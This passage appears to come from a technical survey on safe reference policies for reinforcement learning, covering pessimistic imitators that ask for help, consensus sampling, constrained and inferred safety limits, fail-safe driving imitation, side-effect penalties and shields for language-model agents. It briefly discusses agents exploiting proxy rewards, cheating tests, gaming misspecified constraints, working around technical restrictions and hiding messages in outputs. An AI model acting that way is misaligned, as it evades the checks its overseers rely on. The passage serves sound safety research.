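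The researchers could also check the results. Before relying on any imitator, they ran it, counted crashes or points, and tried different settings. If a task has never been done, nobody can run the imitator and recognize a good result unless a reliable checker exists.

One LessWrong reader objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another suggested that someone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it as well. A reader replied that reward can generalize further than behaviour, since a person might gladly reward an agent for curing malaria even if they would never have thought of its intermediate steps.

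Which reader is right depends on the task. For a proof in Lean, the reward carries over perfectly to new problems, while recordings of mathematicians may never contain the key step. For an agent that has spent hours working around technical restrictions, the proxy reward may no longer track what its designers want, and the recordings show nobody in the same position. The designers could show a trusted person that situation and ask what to do, but only if the imitator signals that it can't infer the answer from the recordings.

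## Imitators that withhold probability when unsure and ask for help

An ordinary imitator has to divide all its probability among actions, even in a situation unlike anything in the recordings. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that can hold some probability back and use it to ask the demonstrator what to do (*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, 2021). Cohen and colleagues propose this pessimistic imitator as a reference policy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Under certain assumptions, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent has no overestimates to exploit.

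### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability to every action in every situation, and each has a weight, the imitator's current probability that this model is the right one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then chooses its next action as follows:

1. It ranks the models by weight.
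2. It keeps a top set. A model stays in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In symbols, with ν standing for a model in the top set and θ for the probability of asking,

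ν_α(a) = min_ν ν(a)  and  θ = 1 − Σ ν_α(a)

The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more models, though never more than 1/α of them.

Suppose only two models remain. Model A has weight 0.8 and model B has weight 0.2, and they disagree about three possible actions.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Bayesian mixture | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.7 |
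| Odd | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Ruinous | 0 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ask for help | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.3 |

The Bayesian mixture gives the ruinous action a probability of 0.06, so an agent that always takes it is only ln(1/0.06), or 2.8 nats, from the reference. The last column applies when α is at most 0.2, which puts both models in the top set. Model A assigns the ruinous action zero probability, so the imitator does too, and the penalty for taking it is infinite. The imitator asks for help 30% of the time.

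With α = 0.3, the imitator excludes model B, copies model A, and never asks for help. This is ideal if A is right. But if B is right, the demonstrator never takes the odd action, and an agent can take it every time with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the imitator.

The danger is greater if the weights are reversed, with 0.8 on B and 0.2 on A, but A is right. With α = 0.3, the imitator copies B and gives the ruinous action a probability of 0.3. The penalty for always taking that action is then 1.2 nats, compared with 1.4 under the Bayesian mixture. An imitator with too large an α can therefore be worse than the Bayesian mixture.

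### What the lower probabilities guarantee

The guarantee requires the true demonstrator τ to be one of the candidate models, with a prior weight w(τ) above zero. Theorem 3 of Cohen and colleagues, which comes from the earlier paper, shows that if α is less than δ · w(τ), the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If w(τ) is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, α has to be below 10⁻⁸.

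The theorem holds because the true model is unlikely ever to lose nearly all its weight. An unlucky run of recordings can reduce that weight, but as long as the demonstrator is producing the actions, the inverse of the weight doesn't rise on average. By Doob's inequality, a standard result, the chance that the weight ever falls to δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the same inequality and explains it through betting. If such a fall were more likely, someone could buy a fair bet, sell it once its price had risen by a set factor, and profit on average.

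Theorem 4 assumes that τ is in the top set. Every policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within b nats of the demonstrator. The proof takes two lines:

ν_α(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action a, because ν_α(a) is the minimum over a set that contains τ.

KL(π ‖ ν_α) = E_π[ ln(π/ν_α) ] ≥ E_π[ ln(π/τ) ] = KL(π ‖ τ)

So the imitation gap is never positive here, though it could be large and positive for an ordinary imitator. The same argument works for χ² divergence, which also grows when the reference gives an action less probability.

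When the payment system fails for the first time, the reward-maximizing variants that undermine an ordinary Bayesian imitator can't make the pessimistic imitator more likely than the customer-support worker to take any particular action. Instead, a variant in the top set predicts that the worker will stop giving ordinary replies, which lowers the imitator's probability of giving them. The imitator then asks for help, and an ordinary reply from the worker counts as evidence against the variant.

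Theorem 4 makes the imitator as safe a reference as the demonstrator, but no safer. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can't do anything the demonstrator never does, but it can still often cause a disaster that the demonstrator would cause one time in a million.

An agent that always has to act can't stay close to this reference when the models disagree. In the worked example, even always choosing the safe action uses ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, of the agent's budget for diverging from the reference at each step, and 100 such steps use 36 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and ideally the demonstrator then takes over. They suggest that designers could give zero reward for a task that ends because the agent declined, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows.

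### How often the imitator asks

Always asking would imitate the demonstrator perfectly and save no work, so it matters how fast the requests die away. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of available actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w(τ) + 12)

where the sum runs over all future steps. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must tend to zero. The total number of requests can still be infinite, since small numbers shrink a great deal when cubed. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and would never stop entirely.

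The bound is very large, about 5 × 10¹⁵ with two actions, a w(τ) of 1% and an α of 0.0001. Since no θ_t³ can exceed one, an imitator could ask for help at every one of its first few quadrillion steps and still satisfy the bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence on α and w(τ) disappointing and suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the imitator takes over. If this raised w(τ) to 50% and α were 0.005, the bound would fall to about a billion.

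In their toy example, the imitator needed far less help. An employee of a travel agency chooses four restaurant features for each of three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't follow their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps, the leading model gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 22%, but another model in the top set gave it 11%, so the imitator used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the employee had to make roughly 4% of the recommendations.

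This result shows that the theoretical bound can be very pessimistic, but the example was easy because the list contained the true model and the same three clients returned thousands of times. The bound also applies only to an imitator acting by itself. An agent pursuing reward will visit different situations, where the models may disagree more, and the theorem doesn't limit its requests for help.

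### Building one from real models

No computer can track the weights of every program that might describe a person. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build a practical version, so they have no experiments with a pessimistic reference. The assumption behind Theorem 3 is also unrealistic for people, because any computer model of a demonstrator will differ from the real one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator would still keep bad events unlikely if the best model on its list does, but they haven't proved this. Designers would also have to estimate w(τ) to choose α, and there is no general method for that.

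An obvious approximation is to train an ensemble of imitators and give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The two-line proof still works even if no member matches the demonstrator, as long as for each action in each situation, at least one member gives that action no more probability than the demonstrator does.

Members trained on the same recordings may fail even this test, because they can all overrate the same action. If ten careful imitators have all seen the same 10,000 tasks without a deletion, each still gives deleting files a probability of at least about 1 in 10,000, even if the demonstrator deletes files far less often. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless designers have a strong argument that the members cover every relevant possibility. Groups of neural networks also gave poor uncertainty estimates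 in the door-opening experiment, which is another reason for caution.

Ensembles have worked better for deciding when to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe 2019 experiments by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator became more robust by deferring to the demonstrator when members of an ensemble disagreed enough. The environments restarted after a failure, so a mistake the ensemble missed did no lasting harm.

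Withheld probability compounds over long outputs. If the models in the top set disagree just enough to leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each word, the chance of finishing a 1,000-word answer without asking for help is about 1 in 23,000. An agent that never asks is therefore at least 10 nats from the reference by the end, even if its answer is ordinary, and this uses up 10 nats of the budget meant to allow improvements.

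Another approach is to train the imitator to minimize the reverse divergence, KL(β ‖ τ), which is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to something the demonstrator never does. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how well a learner can imitate a teacher under this objective, and how much full feedback on each situation helps compared with feedback on single actions. Full feedback is easier to get from a trusted model than from a person, who can say what they would do but not with what probability. Even a small reverse KL is a weaker guarantee than Theorem 4, because it averages over what the imitator does, and the agent may concentrate on actions the imitator rarely takes.

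### When the demonstrator doesn't know either

The number of requests falls over time because the imitator learns from the answers. This helps a travel agency with regular clients, but a task that people do only once may be over before the imitator has learned much. The imitator needs the most help on tasks with no ready reference. If the top set leaves 30% of the probability unassigned through 1,000 unfamiliar steps, someone has to make about 300 decisions.

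On an unsolved mathematical problem, the demonstrator may have no good answer. Theorem 4's guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent with what the demonstrator would do, whether or not the demonstrator would succeed. But a decisive move that mathematicians rarely make already incurs a large KL penalty, and the pessimistic imitator can only increase it. Cohen and colleagues accept that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit a superhuman agent. They aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic.

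A person may also be less trustworthy in the situations the imitator asks about. The designers trusted the support worker because of how the worker handled ordinary customers, which is little evidence about how the worker would handle an agent that has spent hours working around a technical restriction. Asking the person to choose the next action is safer than asking them to approve one the agent has chosen because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous plan that they would never have come up with themselves.

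### Agents that turn to a mentor

Some researchers build the caution into the agent itself instead of using a divergence penalty. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that is pessimistic about how the world works, whereas the imitator above is pessimistic about how a person behaves. Their agent considers enough of its most probable models of the environment to cover a fixed share of the total weight, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It tends to let the mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case.

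The safety theorem for the pessimistic agent relies on the same kind of variant model that makes a Bayesian imitator dangerous. For any event that has never happened, such as the release of a toxic gas, there is a model that matches the true environment until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Experience can't rule this model out, because its predictions have all been correct. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the model, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor, even if its designers didn't describe the event in advance.

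The chance that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time is at most (1 − s)/(c · w), where s is the share of weight that the agent covers, w is the initial weight of the true environment, and c is the variant's weight relative to w. If c · w is 0.001, s must be at least 99.999% for the bound to be 1% or less. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and that the event is simple enough for those models to detect. As with the pessimistic imitator, nobody can run the agent exactly except in very simple worlds.

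This agent does at least as well as its mentor in the long run and can do better. If the mentor flips a coin between two actions and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to favour the better one, however pessimistic it is. A penalty for deviating from the mentor would discourage that improvement. But an agent cautious enough to avoid every simple event that has never happened would also avoid causing useful ones, unless the mentor did so first.

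Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how much help an agent needs from a mentor if a single mistake can be irreparable. They show that without further assumptions, no algorithm can both ask rarely and stay safe. They divide the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one region gives no information about the others. An agent whose requests become rare gets no answer for most regions and has to guess there. In the worst case, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

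They also give an algorithm that works if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent follows its best prediction of the mentor if it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks for help. As the number of steps grows, the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero. The algorithm detects unfamiliar situations by their distance from earlier ones, which is easier to compute than the weights of all possible models.

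The rates depend heavily on n, the number of numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, an agent that acts for T steps makes about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) requests. For a million steps, this is 100,000 requests if n = 1, but about 720,000 if n = 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improved the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2), which lowers these counts to about 32,000 and 530,000. It also extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor in a world where some actions are irreversible. Describing a long agentic task would take far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee would allow the agent to ask at almost every step.

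These agents need a mentor, just as the pessimistic imitator needs a demonstrator. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application. But the mentor doesn't have to act optimally every time. According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the optimal one. That result assumes a limited number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

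### Agreement among several models

Designers with no trustworthy person to ask may still have several models and reason to believe that some are safe, without knowing which. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine such models so that the result inherits the safety of the safest ones.

The designers choose s, the number of models they believe are safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. In each attempt, the algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and asks every model how probable that answer is. It accepts the answer with probability

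(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

If it rejects R answers in a row, it abstains. It is unlikely to accept an answer that only one model would give, however good the answer looks. This matters for harms that nobody can detect by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image.

For any set of unsafe answers, the risk of producing one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm gives each answer the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the pessimistic imitator does. In the worked case with models A and B, it would choose the safe action 70% of the time and abstain 30% of the time. A second attempt would reduce abstention to 9% and still never allow the ruinous action.

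Kalai and colleagues propose this as a way to produce answers, but the combined distribution could also serve as a reference policy. It never gives an answer more than R times the average probability that the safe models give it, so a policy's KL divergence from it is at least the policy's divergence from that average, minus ln R. With R = 20 attempts, ln R is about 3 nats. No model has to match a particular demonstrator, but at least s of them must be safe. Models trained on similar text may share the same faults. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a flaw planted in one model than against prompts that get around the safeguards of many models at once.

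The algorithm also needs the safe models to overlap, meaning that they often give similar probabilities to the same answers. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. This limit is 90% for one attempt and 12% for 20, but making 20 attempts can carry up to 20 times the risk. For language models not designed to overlap, the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer.

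In a small test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. In 30 trials, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained in 37% of trials when allowed one attempt and in none when allowed four. The conditions were ideal because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

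*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a later variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, designed to abstain less often. It keeps the answers it has rejected, and after the last attempt it flips a coin to either abstain or return one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. This gives up some of the protection. Suppose one of three models always gives an unsafe answer that the other two would never give. With a single attempt and a fair coin, the variant would return that answer one time in six, while the original algorithm never would.

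Models are more likely to overlap when there are few possible answers. For yes-or-no decisions, two models overlap exactly as much as they agree. Several models could therefore much more easily decide whether an agent may take a proposed step than write its whole plan.

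## References built from safety constraints

Designers may not know how to carry out a new task, but they can often list outcomes they won't accept, such as deleted files, collisions or overspending. Trust in a reference built from such a list rests on the stated limits rather than on a demonstrator's example.

### Limits on expected cost

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Altman described in a 1999 book. It adds one or more costs to the reward. In the form that Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, use, the agent's problem is to

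maximize J(π, proxy) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d

Here J(π, c) is the total cost that π incurs on average, with later costs weighted less, and d is the highest total the designers will accept.

Designers can train a policy that meets the limit and use it as π_ref, or they can drop the single reference and let the agent choose any policy that meets the limit. The second option works like a divergence penalty that is zero for policies that meet the limit and infinite for all others.

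For harms designers have named, restricting the agent to the allowed set protects better than regularizing it toward a reference from that set, because the limit applies to the trained agent itself. If the limit allows file deletion in one task per thousand, no policy in the set exceeds that rate. But a policy with a KL divergence of one nat from a reference that just meets this limit can delete files in 22% of tasks.

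The set also leaves more room for unusual solutions. In the five-move puzzle, a policy that always succeeds is at least 46 nats from the reference. If none of the moves has a cost, the allowed set contains this policy and the agent is not penalized for using it. But unless cheating has a cost, the set also contains every policy that cheats on the puzzle's test, and nothing restrains the agent from pursuing proxy reward inside the set.

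A low average cost can also include rare disasters. If the cost is the number of files deleted, deleting one file every thousand tasks has the same average cost as deleting a thousand files at once every million tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, notes that limits on expected cost can't certify individual actions.

Hoang and colleagues show how to turn a policy that breaks the limits into one that meets them. They sort its runs into good and bad, then train a new policy to imitate the good runs and avoid the bad ones. If the new policy avoids every run that breaks the limits and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, it meets the limits. The designers need someone who can recognize a violation, but they don't need a cost function. If the original policy breaks the limits in 20% of runs, each remaining run becomes 1.25 times as likely, and the new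 policy is only 0.22 nats from the original. Harms that nobody labelled can remain, and each can become up to 1.25 times as likely. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that avoids every bad run, for instance because of how the environment behaves.

### Inferring a safe set from demonstrations

People sometimes follow limits that nobody has written down. Drivers, for example, have different destinations and tastes, but most keep a safe distance. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that infers such shared limits without knowing what each demonstrator wanted.

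CoCoRL describes a policy by its feature expectations, f(π), which are the discounted totals of features such as speed or time spent close to another car. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, so that J(π, c) = φ · f(π) for some unknown weights φ. Now take two safe policies, π₁ and π₂, and toss a weighted coin before each run to decide which one to follow. If π₁ comes up with probability w, the expected cost of the mixture is

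w · J(π₁, c) + (1 − w) · J(π₂, c) ≤ w · d + (1 − w) · d = d

The mixture is safe whatever φ and d are. CoCoRL therefore allows any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrators'. The agent has to toss the coin only once per run. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, an agent that switches between them at every step may hit it.

This set is very conservative. Suppose one driver speeds for 8 seconds per trip and follows too closely for 2, while another speeds for 2 and follows too closely for 8. CoCoRL allows a policy with 5 seconds of each but not one with 1 second of each, because the demonstrations don't show which features are constrained, and driving slowly might also break a hidden limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe.

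The method also has limited ability to outperform its demonstrators. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, one of the demonstrations is already the best policy in the set. Improvement requires a reward that depends on something else, such as the destination, or a change in the environment.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection, using artificial demonstrators that were safe by design. They compared it with an idealized form of imitation that had the demonstrators' exact policies and chose the best one for each new reward. Imitation got higher returns than CoCoRL when the tasks and traffic stayed the same. It did much worse when the demonstrators had only turned left or right and the agent had to go straight. It became unsafe when the demonstrators had driven among defensive drivers and the agent faced aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe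 in all three settings and got high returns with about 200 demonstrations.

CoCoRL's advantage in changed traffic makes sense, because copied actions have different consequences among aggressive drivers, while CoCoRL keeps the limits on the totals and searches for new actions that stay within them. Part of its safety record, though, comes from a default controller that stopped the car before the intersection and earned no reward when the search found no policy in the allowed set.

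The paper also tests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. The resulting policies usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became more frequent with a new reward, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size. A penalty of 5 for speeding deters an agent that would gain 3 by it but not one that would gain 10, whereas a constraint on speed applies to both.

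The proof assumes that the demonstrators are safe and that the designers know the demonstrators' feature expectations exactly. Estimating these expectations can take a lot of data. With 10 features, 3 limits, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, Lindner and colleagues' theorem requires about 47,000 runs per demonstrator to keep any excess cost below 1% of the maximum with 95% confidence.

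### Actions with a verified fallback

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, check individual actions instead of averages. Their imitator of highway drivers has a safety layer, which works as follows at each step:

1. A neural network proposes an acceleration, forwards and sideways.
2. The program divides the possible actions into boxes and looks for boxes that contain only safe actions. An action is safe if, after it, the car still has a fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, that avoids a collision whatever the other cars do within assumed limits.
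3. If the proposed action lies in a safe box, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the layer moves it to the nearest safe box.
4. The program stores a fallback. If it finds no safe box at the next step, the car carries out the stored fallback.

A car that starts with one safe action therefore always has another. The program can certify a whole box of actions after checking one of them, because it has a limit on how fast the safety margin can change. If the margin is 3 metres at the centre of a box and can fall by at most 2 metres towards the edges, every action in the box leaves a margin of at least 1 metre.

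This imitator would suit use as a reference for further training, though Geiger and Straehle didn't use it that way. They can compute the exact probability density of its actions, which a KL penalty requires. The density is zero outside the safe boxes, so a policy with finite KL divergence from this imitator never takes an action outside them.

Errors can build up faster if the designers train an ordinary imitator and add the layer afterwards, although this is simpler. Let T be the number of steps, ε the total variation distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions of states and actions, and C the highest penalty for poor driving in one step. If the layer is present during training, the imitator's total penalty differs from the demonstrator's by at most 2εTC. If the designers add the layer only after training, and measure ε before adding it, the worst-case difference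 is at least a constant times min(εT², T) · C.

Their example is a car that occasionally drifts towards the vehicle in front. The original imitator has learned to recover from a near-collision, but the added layer instead forces the car onto the hard shoulder. The imitator has no training data from there, and the car never leaves. If each step has a 0.1% chance of this happening, the car spends on average about 5 of 100 steps on the shoulder, or 19 of 200. An imitator trained with the layer can learn to avoid the shoulder or leave it.

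The experiment used about 1,500 car trajectories that drones recorded above a highway. The table shows how often each imitator crashed or left the road, and its average distance from the recorded path. It covers both networks that predict a bell curve over actions and more flexible networks called normalizing flows.

| Training | Crashes, bell curve | Distance, bell curve | Crashes, flow | Distance, flow |
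|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 13% | 0.47 | 11% | 0.44 |
| Penalty for unsafe driving | 22% | 0.48 | 11% | 0.53 |
| Layer added after training | 0% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.59 |
| Layer present in training | 0% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.57 |

The layer prevented every crash but made imitation less accurate. Training with the layer improved accuracy only slightly, so the quadratic error describes the worst case more than what happened here.

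The zeros also depend on the test setup. The test excluded starting positions that were already unsafe, ignored cars once they were behind the imitator, and had the other cars follow their recorded paths. The method becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for two kinds of acceleration, but ten billion for a robot with ten joints.

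### Starting from a reference that breaks the limits

A competent but untrusted policy may still be useful if designers can say what is wrong with it. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, developed a method called SPACE for learning from a reference that may itself break the limits. Each round of training has three steps:

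1. Change the policy slightly to raise its reward.
2. Move it by the smallest amount that brings it within a distance h of the reference.
3. Move it by the smallest amount that brings its expected cost within the limit.

If h is too small, steps 2 and 3 can conflict. For example, when the reference drives at 90 and the limit is 80, no policy within 5 of the reference is legal. SPACE therefore starts with a small h and increases it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous round. The increase is proportional to (J(π, c) − d)², so h grows most when the policy is furthest from the limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the two regions overlap.

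They tested SPACE on five tasks, with five runs each. In one, the agent drove a racing car but could brake at most five times, and its reference came from a human player who scored poorly. The agent first moved towards the human's driving and later away from it, and ended with a much higher reward. SPACE was the only method in their comparison that met the limits in every task. In a task where the agent had to circle within a safe area, letting h grow gave 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

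The comparison with ordinary penalties is less convincing, because Yang and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 1 without tuning it. SPACE also takes time to meet the safety limits, so it can violate them early in training. Its updates rely on local approximations of the reward and cost, so the last step is only approximate.

As h grows, closeness to the reference guarantees less, until only the stated constraints protect against harm. A developer could apply this method to a capable model that works around technical restrictions, and add a constraint on unauthorized outside access. The constraint would target that behavior, but regularizing toward the reference would preserve any bad behavior the developer had missed.

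### A reference that does nothing

The limiting case is the do-nothing reference, which is useless under a KL penalty. Research on side effects gets around this by comparing states of the world instead of action probabilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

β · D(s_t ; s′_t)

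Here s_t is the current state, s′_t is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing (the inaction baseline), and β is a weight like λ. D measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach, averaged over all states. Breaking a vase raises the penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

Penalising an agent for deviating from what would have happened without it can encourage the agent to undo its own useful work. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the result of the agent's last step with what would have happened if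 it had done nothing on that step only. To catch delayed harm, they also compare how each situation would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. With suitable measures of deviation, this stepwise baseline avoided all the bad incentives they tested in small gridworlds, though the agents had a perfect model of what inaction would lead to.

Doing nothing is safe only if the situation stays acceptable without the agent. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driving agent whose baseline is doing nothing would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one for every task.

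The right default also depends on when the agent stops. CoCoRL's car can wait safely before an intersection but not in the middle of it. An agent that hasn't started moving a company's records can safely do nothing, but stopping halfway may leave them unusable. For long tasks, designers therefore need a way to stop safely from every state the agent might reach. Even emergency braking, Geiger and Straehle's fallback, passed their safety test partly because the test left out the cars behind.

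### Constraints on language-model agents

Recent work on language models has mostly used constraints as filters while the model runs, not as references during training. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies CoCoRL's geometry to a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading and writing. The method learns flat boundaries that enclose a safe region from examples labelled safe or unsafe. If a representation falls outside the region, the method moves it back before the model chooses its next word.

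In tests with nine kinds of attack on three models, this reduced the attacks' success rate more than most other defences did and preserved the models' scores on general knowledge. But CoCoRL's proof doesn't carry over, because CoCoRL builds its set only from safe demonstrations, while Chen and colleagues train a classifier that was between 84% and 91% accurate on test examples.

For agents that use software tools, *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield based on a written specification. The shield tracks earlier tool calls and their results, works out which calls would now be unsafe, and changes the model's word probabilities as the model writes a tool's name or arguments. For example, a rule might prevent an agent from paying for a flight before the user has approved the price. The shielded model could serve as a reference that gives forbidden calls no probability. Its reliability depends on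 a second language model, which translates the task description and free-text results into labels that the rules can use.

Rules that check one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence of calls. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) therefore treats safety as a problem of control over time. The designers name a set of failure states, and the guardrail accounts for how close the agent is to them. This could catch a series of harmless-looking steps that leads to a failure, but only if the designers have described that failure and the guardrail can predict where the steps lead.

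Designers could instead train a reference to follow the rules, but it may not follow them on new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks, with and without safety requirements in GPT-5.2's instructions. One such requirement was to warn users about invalid email addresses. On familiar tasks, the small model's imitation error was about the same with and without the requirements (16.5 and 15.8). On new tasks, it rose to 25.9 with the requirements but only to 16.9 without them.

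The gap was larger for a simulated quadcopter, even though the forbidden regions stayed fixed while the destination changed. On new destinations, the student's error was 145 when its teacher avoided these regions and 25 when its teacher ignored them. This may be because a small change in destination changes the direct route only slightly but can switch the best route to the other side of an obstacle. These figures measure imitation error, so they don't show how often a student broke a limit, but they suggest that designers should check the limits on every new task, even if the reference met them in training.

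### Whether limits are easier to state than rewards

The guarantees in this approach cover only the costs that designers named or a method inferred, and they hold only under the assumed dynamics. They also don't guarantee any level of true reward. Under the conditions of Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, a policy earns at least as much true reward as its reference, but a constrained agent has no such minimum. For example, an agent can satisfy a ban on collisions by leaving cars parked on an on-ramp, where they make no progress.

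One can object that constraints just move the specification problem. Lindner and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Slutzky and colleagues describe safety limits as hard to write by hand. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that agents can game misspecified constraints. If the designers of the traffic system banned waits of more than a minute, the agent might hold each car for 59 seconds. Broad rules can also block harmless actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a ban on irreversible changes, which would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette.

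The usual reply is that a few prohibitions are easier to state than a full objective. This is convincing when the harms are few, easy to recognize and the same across tasks. A ban on deleting files without permission makes sense both for an agent that books flights and for one that writes code, and designers can write it without deciding how much a good booking is worth. CoCoRL's results with new tasks and new traffic also show that limits can carry over to settings where copied behaviour doesn't.

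The reply is weaker when the harm is closely tied to the goal. For an insulin pump, limiting dangerously high and low glucose is most of the objective. To write a constraint for the traffic example, the designers would have to foresee that cars might park on the ramp, which they failed to do when they chose the reward. A trusted human-driving reference discourages this parking even if nobody predicted it.

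Designers can combine constraints for the harms they foresee with a divergence penalty for some of those they don't. For a mathematical proof in Lean, limits on spending and outside access may be enough, because the checker keeps invalid proofs from earning reward and unusual steps break no rule. An agent that works for days with real tools can do harm in many more ways, and its designers may have neither a complete list of prohibitions nor a trusted reference to cover the gaps.

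## References taken from offline data by conservative learning

Designers who have neither a trusted demonstrator nor a full list of prohibitions may still have records of past behaviour, such as years of a hospital's treatment decisions or a company's logs of its support staff and software agents. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset like these, without letting it act in the world during training. Each entry gives a state, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next state. The behaviour policy, which chose the recorded actions, is often unknown and may be a mixture of many people's habits.

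A policy trained by imitation would copy both the good and the bad behaviour in offline data. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so it can favour the actions that worked better. A policy that favoured those actions without drifting into untested behaviour would be an attractive reference.

### Why rarely tried actions attract the optimizer

Suppose a hospital's records cover two treatments for the same condition. Doctors gave treatment A 1,000 times, and it worked 600 times. They gave treatment B three times. B really works 30% of the time, but there is a 22% chance that it worked in at least two of those three cases. If so, its recorded success rate is at least two-thirds, and an agent that maximizes recorded success always prescribes B. Trying B on more patients would soon reveal the mistake, but an offline agent can't collect new data.

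More options make this worse. With 100 rare treatments like B, there is a 94% chance that at least one has a perfect record after three cases, and if any do, the agent picks one of them. If nobody has ever tried an action, a neural network still estimates its value by extrapolating from other actions. The errors also spread, because the estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of whichever next action looks best, so one overrated action makes every path that leads to it look better.

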